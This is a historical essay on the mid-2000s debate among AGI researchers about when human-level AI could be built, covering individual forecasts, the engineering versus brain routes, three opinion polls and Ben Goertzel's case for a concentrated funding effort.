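# The mid-2000s dispute over how soon human-level AI could be built

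## The question and the people who argued about it

Between about 2004 and 2009, a few dozen researchers argued about how soon anyone could build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can learn and solve problems across many domains, as a person can. Some thought a well-funded team could do it with roughly the computer science and cognitive science of the time. Others expected to wait until neuroscientists had explained the brain or computers were much faster, and some thought the goal was very distant no matter what anyone did. Nobody had a working system, so they argued mostly about what was still missing and who could supply it.

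### The goal, and why most researchers avoided it

AGI is the opposite of narrow AI, which is software that solves one kind of problem and cannot apply what it learns to other kinds. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could not play draughts. No AGI existed in 2005, but a hypothetical example is a program that joins an office as a new clerk would, learns the accounts in its first month and the shipping rules in its second, picks up chess from a colleague, and learns new subjects faster because of the old ones.

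That last ability mattered a lot to the people who popularised the term. Pennachin and Goertzel wrote *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of a 2006 book that gave the research its name. In it, they said they wanted a system that gets better at unfamiliar kinds of problem as it gains experience, and that uses its general and specialised skills together. Beyond solving problems, they wanted it to control itself and to have worries and feelings of its own.

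"Human-level AI" was the more common phrase at mainstream conferences. Goertzel (2007) disliked it because he thought it set the target too low and because he could not see what "human level" would mean for a mind quite unlike a human one. He and Pennachin thought that passing the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation, was sufficient but not necessary to prove general intelligence. The choice of test affects any forecast, because a machine that can pass for human should take longer to build than one that can learn any trade but doesn't always talk like a person.

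The founders of AI wanted to build human-level AI from the beginning and expected to succeed quickly. When John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, they hoped ten scientists could make a significant advance in one summer. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes the workshop among its five test cases. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Later projects with general ambitions also fell short, including Japan's Fifth Generation programme and Cyc, an American attempt to enter all of common sense into a computer as statements in formal logic.

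Partly because of this record, most of the field moved during the 1970s and 1980s to special-purpose solutions for specific problems, according to Wang's online introduction, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007). By the mid-2000s, according to Pennachin and Goertzel, work on AGI had a bit of a bad reputation, rather as if its practitioners were building a perpetual motion machine. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had attacked the field's promises since 1965, said in 2007 that he had won and the researchers had given up.

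The AGI researchers accepted that the old projects had failed but disagreed with their colleagues about why. Pennachin and Goertzel blamed the failure of the Fifth Generation on its lack of any underlying theory of mind. They thought the rest of the field had wrongly concluded that one should not try to put all the pieces together. This diagnosis suited them, since they had a theory of mind and a design to offer. But if the designs were at fault rather than the ambition, the earlier failures were little evidence of how a better design would do.

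### How a community formed, 2004 to 2008

The first opportunities to discuss the question came within mainstream AI research. In October 2004 AAAI, the main American society for AI research, held eight symposia in Arlington, Virginia, one of them on human-level intelligence. Patrick Winston of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Nicholas Cassimatis chaired it. *Novamente* (Looks, Goertzel and Pennachin, 2004), a paper presented there, described a system that ran several AI methods together on one shared store of knowledge. Ben Goertzel, a mathematician by training, was chief executive of Novamente LLC, a small software company, and soon became the group's main organiser and its most persistent advocate of a funded programme.

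Wang, who took part in most of what followed, dates the revival to roughly 2004 to 2007 and identifies two groups in it. Established researchers used the field's anniversaries to call for a return to its original aim, while outsiders published books with bold titles and complete designs for a thinking machine. The two groups met in May 2006.

Two gatherings took place a week apart that month. The Singularity Summit was held at Stanford University on 13 May; "singularity" here means a point at which machines improve themselves so fast that people can no longer foresee what follows. On 20 and 21 May, the Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit directed by Goertzel's colleague Bruce Klein, held the first AGI workshop in Bethesda, Maryland. Wang puts the attendance at around 40 researchers. The blogger LaBlogga (2006), who covered both events in *Seminal Singularity and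 AGI events*, complained that people worked alone, lacked a shared vocabulary (especially on the singularity side) and preferred theory to action.

KurzweilAI's *PowerPoints for First Artificial General Intelligence workshop available* (2006) lists the main speakers and their employers, and several of them return throughout the dispute:

- Stan Franklin, a computer scientist at the University of Memphis, was building LIDA, a model of the mind that puts a number of psychological and neuroscientific theories into software.
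- Sam Adams, a senior engineer at IBM, led a project called Joshua Blue, which tried to simulate a mind with ideas from complexity theory and evolutionary computation.
- Pei Wang, of Temple University in Philadelphia, was the author of NARS, a reasoning system that learns from experience and has to manage with too little knowledge and too little computing time.
- Hugo de Garis, then at Utah State University and by the next spring at Wuhan University in China, evolved small neural networks in special hardware and planned to join tens of thousands of them into an "artificial brain".
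- Steve Grand, of Cyberlife Research, had made the computer game *Creatures*, whose animals learn and breed.

These five also sat on a panel about bottlenecks and timing with Goertzel and two others. *Panel Discussion* (Franklin, de Garis and colleagues, 2006) is a printed record of it. Peter Voss is not on KurzweilAI's list, but he contributed a chapter to the 2006 book. He ran a company, Adaptive A.I. (or a2i2), and worked on a system of cooperating neural-network algorithms that imitated what biological networks do without modelling them closely.

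Goertzel remembered the workshop as probably the first large collision between academic AI researchers and "radical futurists". He found the gap between them surprisingly small, and thought that many of the academics were more interested in general and even superhuman intelligence than they liked to admit at work. He is not a neutral witness, but if he was even partly right, AI researchers' public caution in those years understated what some of them thought possible. He also guessed that at least 50 out of 2,000 people at an AI conference now wanted to talk about human-level intelligence, which he considered progress.

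A second Singularity Summit followed in San Francisco in September 2007. By then the AGI group was preparing its own conference. Williams's *CFP* (2007), the call for papers she sent to a mailing list for specialists in knowledge representation, gave priority to projects with a coherent theory of intelligence as a whole, an engineering plan to carry it out, and some existing results. The conference's programme committee had forty members, including researchers at IBM, Intel and Los Alamos National Laboratory, and Douglas Lenat of Cyc.

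The conference, AGI-08, met at the University of Memphis from 1 to 3 March 2008. Franklin chaired it, and AAAI cooperated. According to the announcement, which one blog carried as *taking ai to next level* (2008), 100 researchers would attend, most of them with doctorates and posts in universities or companies. The organisers accepted 49 papers. Only one of the seven technical sessions dealt with neural networks and models of the brain. It had four talks, including one by de Garis about an artificial brain that he was now building in China. The other sessions were largely about cognitive architectures (designs for how memory, reasoning and action fit together in one system), logic, language, learning methods and characters in virtual worlds. A separate workshop afterwards covered the social and ethical consequences, on the grounds that futurist meetings often discussed them without enough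 knowledge of the technical work.

Three other people shaped the argument mostly from outside this circle. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for reading machines and speech recognition, published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005 and reached far more readers than anyone in Bethesda. Jeff Hawkins, the designer of the PalmPilot handheld computer, proposed a theory of the cerebral cortex in *On Intelligence* (2004) and founded a company, Numenta, to turn it into software. Drew McDermott, a professor at Yale University who had criticised inflated claims in AI since the 1970s, attacked Kurzweil's reasoning in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006). Goertzel replied a year later in the same journal with *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007). He rejected McDermott's objections and thought Kurzweil had described one plausible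 path, emulating the human brain, but he also thought that AI quite unlike a human might get there first by learning to act in virtual worlds.

### Two routes

Goertzel's reply contains the main division in the dispute, between an engineering route and a brain route to AGI. Researchers on the engineering route try to build AGI from computer science and cognitive science without waiting for a full account of the brain. They may borrow from neuroscience, as Franklin did, but they do not depend on it. Researchers on the brain route try to reach AGI through neuroscience, and this route has two forms that are easy to confuse.

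Reverse engineering the brain means finding the principles by which it works and implementing them in software. Hawkins, for example, thought that the cortex stores a model of the world and uses it to predict what comes next, and he wanted to program that principle without copying anybody's neurons. Whole brain emulation means copying a brain's structure in enough detail that the simulation behaves like the original, even if nobody understands why. Emulation needs less theory than reverse engineering, but it needs much better scans and probably far more computing power. Writers of the time used the terms loosely. Goertzel described Kurzweil's scenario as brain emulation, while Kurzweil himself mostly wrote about reverse engineering.

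Among people who called their work AGI, the engineering route was much more popular than the brain route. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), prepared for a talk in Shanghai that June, Wang sorted thirteen active projects by what each was trying to reproduce: the brain's structure, human behaviour, practical capability, a set of mental functions, or a general principle of rationality. Only two, Hawkins's and de Garis's, were trying to reproduce the brain's structure. De Garis's project fits the brain route badly, since he evolved its modules from scratch and human designers decided how to connect them. Wang chose the thirteen himself and required a clear aim at AGI, so the count describes this community and not AI or neuroscience at large. It also suggests some caution about the community's optimism, because people who thought AGI had to wait for brain science had little reason to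 start an AGI project or travel to Memphis.

### What could set the date

Suppose a family is waiting to move into a new house. The plasterers and the electrician are ready, but the windows will not arrive for eight weeks. Hiring four more plasterers would not bring the moving date forward, but a faster window supplier would. The windows are the binding constraint, the missing input that sets the date. The constraint can also change, because once the windows are in, everyone may be waiting for the electrician.

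Most of the disagreement about AGI was about which input limited progress. People disputed how soon AGI would arrive, whether trying harder could bring it sooner, and whether neuroscience or hardware would set the date regardless of what anyone did in software.

The answers depend on each other. Anyone who thought the ideas for AGI were largely in place, and only money and programmers were missing, had reason to want a concentrated effort, meaning a large, deliberately funded programme to build AGI, which its advocates compared to the Manhattan Project. Such a person would also tend to give a conditional forecast, a date that holds only if some condition is met, such as adequate funding. Conditional forecasts are awkward to score because, if the money never comes, the date can pass without showing that the forecaster was wrong. Someone who thought neuroscience was the constraint would expect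 the same money to achieve very little if spent on programmers, though it might still help if spent on brain scanners.

Forecasters who thought hardware was decisive usually reasoned from brain-equivalent computing power, the number of operations per second they thought sufficient to do what a human brain does. But a clever program might need less, and an emulation that reproduces much irrelevant biology might need more. So two people could agree about how fast computers would improve and still disagree about how soon AGI could be built.

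Many people at the time said that AGI would come through gradual progress, but they meant two different things by it. Some expected narrow AI to broaden slowly, with each generation of programs covering a few more tasks until the collection amounted to general intelligence. Others expected understanding of the brain to improve slowly until it was good enough to make AGI possible. A better medical-diagnosis program would therefore encourage the first group but not the second, which was waiting for advances such as a good account of how the cortex learns.

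The engineering camp had its own objection to the idea that narrow AI would become general by itself. Pennachin and Goertzel thought that work on separate problems contributes to AGI, but less than most researchers assumed, because the best way to build one mental ability in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it inside a complete system. If they were right, researchers could keep improving chess programs and theorem provers for a long time and still have most of the work on AGI ahead of them.

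## The dates that researchers gave between 2005 and 2007

People in the AGI circle gave dates freely, mostly in talks and interviews, and seldom showed how they had reached them. Voss (2006) published his at the start of 2006. Goertzel (2007) offered three in a talk he gave after the Bethesda workshop and published early the next year. Ronald Bailey, science correspondent of the magazine *Reason*, attended the second Singularity Summit in September 2007, and his article *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey 2007) reports what Voss and Kurzweil said there about timing. *Hugo de Garis* (Nason 2007) is an interview with de Garis from the same month. Kurzweil's 2005 book gives one more date, and AI Impacts, a research group that collects AI forecasts, summarizes the argument behind that date in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*.

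| Speaker | Date of statement | Forecast | Condition | What the speaker was forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voss | Early 2006 | Under ten years; his own company's projection was three to six (2009 to 2012) | None | AGI |
| Voss, in Bailey | September 2007 | "Almost certainly" under ten years, "quite likely" under five | None | "AIs", at a meeting about smarter-than-human machines |
| Goertzel | 2006 talk, published early 2007 | 2020 | A concerted effort to fund the field | Powerful AGI by the engineering route |
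| Goertzel | Same talk | About five years | Enough money for Novamente, and everything going right | AGI from his own system |
| Goertzel | Same talk | About 2040 | No other route gets there first | AGI by the brain route |
| Kurzweil, in Bailey | September 2007 | Before 2030 | None | "AIs" |
| Kurzweil, in AI Impacts | 2005 | Mid-2040s | None | The singularity |
| De Garis, in Nason | September 2007 | This century | None | "Massively intelligent machines" |
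| De Garis, in Nason | September 2007 | This century | China attracts foreign researchers and keeps them | "Real A.I." from international teams in China |

### What each of them expected

Voss was the most confident. In early 2006 he thought that nobody needed to invent any more fundamental technology, which he admitted was a strong claim. He repeated it in September 2007 to an audience of about 600 in San Francisco. His near date stayed at 2012, since he said six years in early 2006 and five years in September 2007. His outer limit moved from 2016 to 2017 because he said "less than ten years" both times.

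Voss also expected an AGI to improve itself far beyond human ability within months. He knew that some people expected this to take a day and others twenty to fifty years. He therefore gave nearly the same date for AGI and vastly superhuman machines, whereas Kurzweil put them about fifteen years apart.

Kurzweil's earlier date is usually given as 2029. In 2017 he was still calling it "the consistent date I've predicted" (Futurism, *Ray Kurzweil claims the singularity will happen by 2045*). The later date, 2045, is when, by his calculation, the computing capacity that people produce each year will be a billion times more powerful than all of today's human intelligence. He did not count the early 2030s as a singularity because he thought machines would not yet have expanded intelligence enough.

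At the 2007 summit he also predicted that within fifteen years a $1,000 laptop would have enough computing power to simulate a human brain. That would be 2022, so he was allowing several years between having the hardware and having the AI.

Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, doubted at the same meeting that progress was speeding up in every field, noting that world economic output had grown by a steady 1.6% a year for a century and that life expectancy had not accelerated either. Kurzweil replied that he was mainly talking about information technology, and that output figures don't reflect how much better products have become. Norvig had also collected forecasts that underestimated progress. In a 1986 novel by Arthur C. Clarke, set 1,500 years in the future, people can save only a few billion pages of text and search them one user at a time, which Google had surpassed within twenty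 years.

De Garis gave the loosest dates. He expected machines far beyond human ability this century, and a war in its second half between people who wanted to build them and people who did not. He thought China could assemble the teams to build real AI if it offered high salaries and free speech, and that it might become a democracy in ten to fifteen years. In the same interview he told readers to expect "artificial brains" in China within a few years, but he meant his existing project with evolved neural networks, which now had a team of ten and was much more modest than AGI. A reader who skimmed the interview could wrongly conclude that he expected thinking machines by 2010.

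Salesmanship may well have had some effect on the short dates. Voss and Goertzel both ran companies that needed money, and an investor is more likely to pay for something due in five years than in fifty. But de Garis also had a project to promote, and he was content to say "this century".

Some senior researchers declined to give dates. *AAAI Fellows' Symposium* (Chao and Aggarwal, 2006) contains notes from a July 2006 meeting of the AAAI Fellows, a group of distinguished members of the society. One of McCarthy's headings was "When will we have human-level AI? Kurzweil's blunder", but the notes give no date under it. He expected human-level AI to come from individuals doing basic research, whose discoveries can't be dated in advance, rather than from programmes that committees recommend. He proposed fellowships for young researchers, of whom perhaps one in twenty would break through.

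### Forecasts with an "if" in them

Kurzweil dated the arrival of AI to 2029 and the singularity to 2045. Goertzel's 2020 should be compared with the first of these dates, which makes the gap between the two men nine years rather than 25. Even that gap is hard to interpret, because Kurzweil was predicting what would happen, while Goertzel was giving a date he thought people could meet if they tried.

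In his talk, Goertzel said that AGI by computer science could "quite possibly" arrive by 2020 if someone made a concerted effort to fund the area, and added that nobody was really doing so. He did not say that he expected AGI in 2020 without such an effort. He said he had picked the number "not quite out of a hat" and liked how it sounded, but had no time to give his reasons. He also thought it much easier to predict what will happen than when, and observed that Microsoft could not say how long the next version of Windows would take.

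A forecast that assumes good funding can differ greatly from one that doesn't. Suppose a researcher thinks that a well-funded field would have a 60% chance of building AGI by 2020, that a poorly funded one would have a 5% chance, and that the chance of good funding is 10%. The overall chance of AGI by 2020 is then 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.05, or about 10%. The researcher could honestly say that AGI will probably come by 2020 with proper funding, and still bet heavily against it coming by then. A sceptic might seem to disagree completely with the researcher even if both put the overall chance at 10%.

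The five-year date applied only if "everything went right". Anyone can check whether Novamente got its money, but an outsider can't check whether everything went right separately from whether the project worked. Five years was how long the project would take with no mishaps. If a project has six stages, each with an 80% chance of going to plan, all six will go to plan only about a quarter of the time. At the time, Goertzel had three people working on the system full time and thought they had implemented perhaps 40% of it.

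Goertzel gave no date for the engineering route without extra funding. The closest he came to an ordinary forecast was about 2040 for the brain route, though he allowed that AGI built some other way might arrive first and help to map the brain. Kurzweil expected AI before 2030, largely by way of the brain. Goertzel thought that approach would take about a decade longer, even though his headline date was earlier than Kurzweil's.

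Dates can also be hard to compare when forecasters don't say how sure they are. To address this, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) asked 549 people, mostly AI researchers and philosophers of AI, for the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. The survey ran in 2012 and 2013, and the 170 who replied gave median answers of 2022, 2040 and 2075. Any of these would be a fair answer to "when will it come?", yet they span 53 years. Goertzel's "quite possibly" might be closer to a 10% date, at least if one leaves out the funding, while Voss's "almost certainly" in under ten years is at least a 90% date. Voss's forecast is therefore much bolder, although the two dates, 2017 and 2020, are only three years apart.

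### The panel of May 2006

The Bethesda workshop ended with a panel on the question "What are the bottlenecks, and how soon to AGI?" The panelists were Franklin, de Garis, Adams, Wang, Grand, Goertzel, Eric Baum and Phil Goetz. Franklin and colleagues published the discussion, which runs to eleven pages. A blogger who had studied AI at the University of Birmingham watched the video and wrote it up in *How soon to Artificial General Intelligence?*, which lists the obstacles the panel named.

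The panellists wanted more money and more researchers, and they found the programming languages of the day cumbersome. They also complained that too much research dealt with toy problems, which do not impress investors. The funding problem was therefore partly circular, since a field without money can afford little except toy problems.

Other obstacles came from the task itself. A system that could generalise as widely as AGI requires would be very complex. Some designs were also meant to be emergent, which means that intelligence should appear only once the parts are working together. A builder cannot test such a system piece by piece. This makes engineering harder and forecasting harder still, because a half-finished system may show no sign of progress.

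The panel also named ignorance. The blogger wrote bluntly that nobody knew how to build an intelligent machine, or even what the goal was. The researchers disagreed about what counts as AI, took very different approaches to it, and had no common vocabulary. When somebody asked whether the field had become a science yet, the only panellist to answer said no, it had always been an engineering discipline. Everyone agreed that they needed to collaborate more.

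The blogger's list of bottlenecks includes neither slow computers nor poor knowledge of the brain. A blogger's summary is limited evidence, and "ignorance" could cover a good deal of neuroscience. Still, these were mostly researchers taking the engineering route, and a funder could have relieved most of the shortages they complained about.

The blogger reported that some panellists expected AGI within the next decade and others towards the end of the century, without saying who had said what. Goertzel's talk later that year would put him near the early end. If the panel could not agree on the goal, some of this spread may have come from eight people dating different things. The rest presumably reflects real disagreement about how hard the job was, and nobody had a list of the remaining steps that could have settled it. LaBlogga, writing on the day the workshop closed, suggested that the meetings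 should produce such a list as a technology roadmap, and that regular workshops should work through it as technical committees do in electrical engineering.

### Three polls

The individual forecasts come from a handful of people who had chosen to work on AGI or write books about it. Three polls from the same years covered a wider group.

William Bainbridge published the first of these estimates in 2005. He surveyed 26 contributors to a series of reports on "converging technologies" (nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science). He asked them when each of many inventions would arrive and how much it would benefit humanity. One item was having enough computing power and scientific knowledge to build machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain". The median answer was 2085, and the respondents rated its benefit 5.6 out of 10.

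Few of the 26 worked in AI, according to AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey*. A sample of the contributors included a director at the National Science Foundation, someone from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and someone from HP's laboratories. We can learn from their answer what well-informed people in other technical fields assumed, but very little about what AI researchers knew. Their answer of 2085 is also more pessimistic than it looks, because the question was only about when people would be able to build such a machine, which should come before anyone has built one.

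The second poll took place in 2006 at AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College for the fiftieth anniversary of the original workshop. Those present included every living participant from 1956, many prominent AI researchers, a group of graduate students on grants from DARPA, the American defence research agency, and a few theoreticians. They voted with wireless handsets on 39 multiple-choice questions over three days. The organisers did not publish the results, but Müller and Bostrom later obtained them and printed three questions from the first day. Two of these offered the same choice of answers:

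| Earliest date | Machines can simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence (123 answers) | People understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought (110 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 5% | 11% |
| 11 to 25 years | 2% | 14% |
| 26 to 50 years | 11% | 22% |
| More than 50 years | 41% | 40% |
| Never | 41% | 14% |

The first column shows the famous result that 82% thought the goal was more than fifty years away or impossible. The question asked for the earliest date, so a respondent's most likely date would be later still. However, "every other aspect of human intelligence" asks for a good deal more than AGI does. The phrase comes from the 1956 proposal, quoted in Moor (2006), *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*, in which the founders conjectured that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other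 feature of intelligence". A respondent could expect a machine to learn any job and still vote "never" because it would not have a sense of humour. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* includes comments by Luke Muehlhauser, who pointed out that some voters may have taken the question to include consciousness, and that many of them were probably students rather than experts.

The second column gives some support to the idea that the wording made people more likely to choose "never". About 46% thought researchers would understand the brain's architecture well enough within fifty years, but only 19% thought machines would have all of human intelligence by then. The third question, about understanding the brain's basic operations or "mental steps", produced a similar figure to the 46%. Of 89 voters, 44 chose fifty years or less, including five who said people already understood enough. If these voters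 had thought ignorance of the brain was the only obstacle, the figures for understanding the brain and for building the machines should have been much closer. Either they saw another obstacle beyond neuroscience, or the phrase "every other aspect" had put them off.

The third poll came from inside the AGI movement. Klein, the organiser of the Bethesda workshop, asked online in 2007 "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?" and received 888 answers. About half of them named a date before 2050. AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey* describes the respondents only as "friends" of an unspecified kind. Klein worked at Novamente and the Singularity Institute, so he probably drew heavily on people who already took the idea seriously. The sample was much larger than Bainbridge's 26, but its size would not correct for that bias.

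Klein asked about machines that surpass people, which sounds like a harder target than Bainbridge's, but got earlier dates. Bainbridge asked only about the means to build a machine that matches the brain, and got 2085. So the difference must come mainly from who answered. Later polls fit this explanation. In the table of surveys in Grace's *A summary of AI surveys* (2015), attendees of a 2009 AGI conference put the even-odds date at 2040. Grace noticed that in most surveys that included an even-odds question, the answer fell between 2040 and 2050, and thought this was mostly a sign that people talk to one another and hear the same famous predictions.

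Of the three polls, AI@50 is the best evidence of how unusual Voss and Goertzel were among people who knew the field, though none of the polls can establish when AGI was likely to arrive. Only 6 of the 123 voters chose "within ten years". The voters were also no more hopeful than the profession had been a generation earlier. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to reach "intelligence at adult human level". The median answer, in Grace's table, was fifty years, or 2022. Thirty-four years after Michie's survey, most of the Dartmouth voters thought it was still more than fifty years away, if it was possible at all.

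## The case for a concentrated effort

Few of the AI researchers who expected to wait fifty years for AGI were trying to build it, and Goertzel thought this was a large part of the reason for the wait. He made his case for a big programme in pieces, across talks, essays and interviews between 2006 and 2008. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Almost nobody is working on AGI.
2. Researchers already have most of the ideas they need, and what remains is to combine them in one system.
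3. A team can build and test that system in software, without slow physical experiments.
4. The brain route is no quicker, because it has to wait for neuroscientists.
5. Money and people are therefore the binding constraint, and a funder who supplies them can bring the date forward.

### Evidence and judgement in the argument

The best evidence for the shortage of researchers came from Goertzel (2007), who guessed that 50 people in 2,000 at an AI conference wanted to discuss human-level AI, and recalled that mainstream conferences had held no workshops on it five years earlier. Wang's survey of the same year covered only thirteen projects. These figures are rough, but they all suggest that few researchers were working on human-level AI.

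It is unclear what a funder should conclude from the scarcity of AGI research. A field can be empty because researchers have overlooked it or because they have looked and judged it too hard. Goertzel partly conceded the second explanation. He thought people avoided AGI because it was harder in practice than narrow AI and harder mathematically than the theory of machines with unlimited computing power.

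Goertzel gave the plainest statement of the judgement that the ideas were already available, in an essay that a blog reposted as *What Is AGI* (2008). He wrote that researchers in AI and cognitive science had produced the important insights, and that what remained was "to put all the pieces together" in a suitable architecture. But in the same essay he called it misleading to think of a mind as a toolkit of separate methods. So the pieces he had in mind were ideas about memory, learning and reasoning rather than finished programs that a team could combine, and nobody had yet shown how to make those ideas work as one mind.

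Voss made a similar claim more strongly. In his 2002 essay *Essentials of general intelligence*, he argued that the hardware and software of the day were adequate for AGI "given the right design". He had a working prototype and a theory that general intelligence needs only a limited number of tightly integrated components, though the essay deals mainly with roughly animal-level thinking. By 2006 he had dropped the proviso about design and said that the pieces of the puzzle were "out there now". He also concluded that no government could prevent AGI, because too many people around the world already had the essential information.

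The two founders agreed that the pieces needed for AGI already existed, but they had different pieces in mind. Voss relied on cooperating neural-network algorithms, while one of Goertzel's main components was a logic engine that handles probabilities. If the ideas had been ready for use, one would expect the people closest to the subject to agree on which ones they were. Goertzel's answer was that he expected many designs to work, just as people now fly in helicopters, propeller planes, jets and rockets. That may be right, but the comparison would be more persuasive if at least one AGI design had already been shown to work.

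Goertzel's argument about speed was stronger. A programmer can change a program in the morning and test it that afternoon, while a biologist may wait months for a result. But he planned to teach his system much as one teaches a child, which also takes time. Nason (2007), in *Ben Goertzel*, an interview published that October, asked him how long it would take. Goertzel found this hard to say and had only a gut feeling that the system would learn faster than a human child. He also wanted it to master each stage of development before starting the next, so a flaw that affected only abstract reasoning could stay hidden until the team had finished all the earlier stages.

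Goertzel expected the brain route to take until about 2040 because he thought scientists did not understand higher cognition at all. But slow progress in neuroscience would not show that anyone could build a mind without it. Goertzel called the computer-science approach the riskier of the two, since "maybe the designs we think of will fail".

Goertzel told Nason that most earlier AGI projects had failed for purely conceptual reasons, not for lack of hardware or funding. If so, money becomes the limiting factor only once somebody has a sound design, and the argument for a concentrated effort depends on whether somebody had one in 2007. Goertzel told Nason that "we got the AGI design right" and that he knew of nobody else who had.

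This is a much better argument for funding Novamente than for funding the field. If Goertzel was right, a programme that divided its money among a dozen teams would have spent most of it on flawed designs. A funder would also have found the claim hard to check, because Goertzel kept debating whether to publish the 350-page manuscript that fully described the design or keep it secret.

### "If we really tried"

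Goertzel gave the effort a timetable in a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", though the ten years applied only if people really tried. Later accounts date the talk to 2006 or 2007, but 2006 is very likely right. In a live report from the 2009 Singularity Summit, The New Atlantis (2009) reported that Goertzel dated the talk to 2006 and said he now had just seven years left, which also gives a target of 2016. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies posted a sequel, *Nine Years to a Positive Singularity*, in August 2008. Its title fits the same countdown if he gave that talk in 2007.

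The title of the 2006 talk implied a singularity by 2016, a harder goal than AGI. Yet in his other talk that year, he gave 2020 as the date for powerful AGI. Both dates assumed a serious effort. He may have had different amounts of effort in mind, or he may not have held either date firmly.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project reached a wider public in April 2007, when Futurismic's *The AI Manhattan Project* reported on an essay by Goertzel. According to the report, he claimed that an effort of that kind could produce AGI in less than a decade. This estimate was for a large programme, whereas his five-year estimate months earlier was for his own company, so the two are not directly comparable.

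By October Goertzel sounded more confident. He told Nason that a singularity by 2015 was "not an absurdity" and that one by 2020 should be "patently achievable" with a concerted focus. About a year earlier, he had described AGI, not a singularity, as quite possible by 2020. Novamente had since moved into a new line of business, but he did not mention any technical result that would explain the change in his prediction.

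Goertzel also used a story about George Dantzig, who later became a famous mathematician. In 1939, as a graduate student at Berkeley, Dantzig arrived late to a statistics class and copied two problems from the blackboard, thinking they were homework. He handed in solutions some days later, apologising for the delay because the problems had seemed harder than usual. They were well-known statements that nobody had proved. Goertzel used the story to suggest that AGI researchers may fail to solve a problem because everyone has told them how hard it is.

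Dantzig's story shows that a problem can be easier than its reputation, but it doesn't show that AGI is such a problem. Students who mistake an open problem for homework and get nowhere don't have their stories told. Dantzig also had two precise statements to prove and a professor who could recognise a correct proof, while the Bethesda panel could not agree on what AGI was. The story is an especially weak argument for funding, because Dantzig solved his problems without any. In 1956 the founders of AI had no reputation for difficulty to discourage them, and they still fell far short.

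### What the money would have bought

The system that Goertzel wanted to finish was the Novamente Cognition Engine. He told Nason that an AGI needs an overall architecture, a way to represent knowledge, a way to learn and a method by which people can teach it. The software was meant to supply everything except the teaching. It had three main algorithms:

- **Probabilistic Logic Networks** combined formal logic with probability, so that the system could draw conclusions from uncertain information.
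- **MOSES**, which began as Moshe Looks's doctoral thesis, learned small computer programs that met a given specification. It used a method modelled on evolution and guided by probability.
- **Economic attention allocation** decided which pieces of knowledge and which procedures deserved the system's attention at any moment.

Goertzel believed that any one of these could in principle lead to a thinking machine, but that none would work alone on a realistic computer. The obstacle is combinatorial explosion, the exponential growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets more complex. If a program has ten options at each step, there are 1,000 possible sequences of three steps and ten billion of ten steps. Novamente's algorithms were supposed to keep this under control by passing parts of a problem to one another. For example, when the logic engine had too many lines of reasoning to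 explore, MOSES would help it discard the unpromising ones.

This cooperation was the main technical bet, and Goertzel could not yet demonstrate it as fully as he could explain it. In *Virtual Easter Egg Hunting*, he worked through how the processes would jointly control a character in a simulated world. He called the paper a thought experiment and described the version of the system at the time as incomplete.

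Goertzel (2007) also proposed how the system would acquire a self. If it kept using its entries for "cat", "mouse", "tail" and "furry" together, for example, it would detect the pattern and create a new entry for the group, which it could then reason about. By recognising patterns in its own behaviour in the same way, it would build a model of itself, which would influence its later behaviour. Goertzel thought this feedback could produce reflective awareness, if he could get it to work.

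Novamente taught its AI in a simulated world it had built on a free video-game engine. The AI and a human teacher each controlled a humanoid figure. The AI could walk around and pick things up, and the teacher could type messages to it. Goertzel chose a simulation over a robot because it cost less and suited a team that worked in different places. In 2006 the lessons were still about playing fetch and remembering that a hidden object exists. He hoped that potentially millions of users of online worlds such as Second Life would later do much of the teaching, much as Google had benefited from the links people put in their web pages.

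Goertzel measured progress by stages adapted from the Swiss developmental psychologist Jean Piaget. The first was infancy, followed by a stage with a richer variety of mental operations, then abstract reasoning, and finally full self-understanding, after which an AI might rewrite its own mind. Novamente was still at the infant stage. Goertzel thought a fully functional artificial infant was about a year away with "a bit more funding", and that it needed seven to ten person-years of programming and testing.

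By these figures, his three full-time staff would have needed two and a half to three and a half years, so finishing in one year would have meant hiring roughly four to seven more people. A funder could have tested his judgement quite cheaply by granting this small request. But he gave no comparable estimate for the later stages, where an AGI would have to show most of the abilities that make it general.

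Novamente had not found anyone to fund its AGI work. Software consulting supported the company from 2001 to 2006, and AGI was a spare-time project for most of that period. Customers such as the National Institutes of Health and a US Army intelligence command used parts of the system to find patterns in data or analyse language, but none wanted to fund a machine that could understand itself. Early in 2007 the company turned to characters for virtual worlds, because this business was closer to its long-term goal. Goertzel's curriculum vitae, Goertzel (2021), lists a team that included 15 programmers and scientists, and a product called PetBrain that controlled virtual pets. PetBrain was due to launch in an online children's game in April 2010.

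Despite talk of a Manhattan Project, which employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, Goertzel's later requests were small. After starting OpenCog, an open-source successor to Novamente's system, he said that checking whether the design worked would not need money on that scale. He thought $10 million a year for a decade would be ample, and that $1.5 million a year might bring "amazing results" within three years, given care and not too much bad luck.

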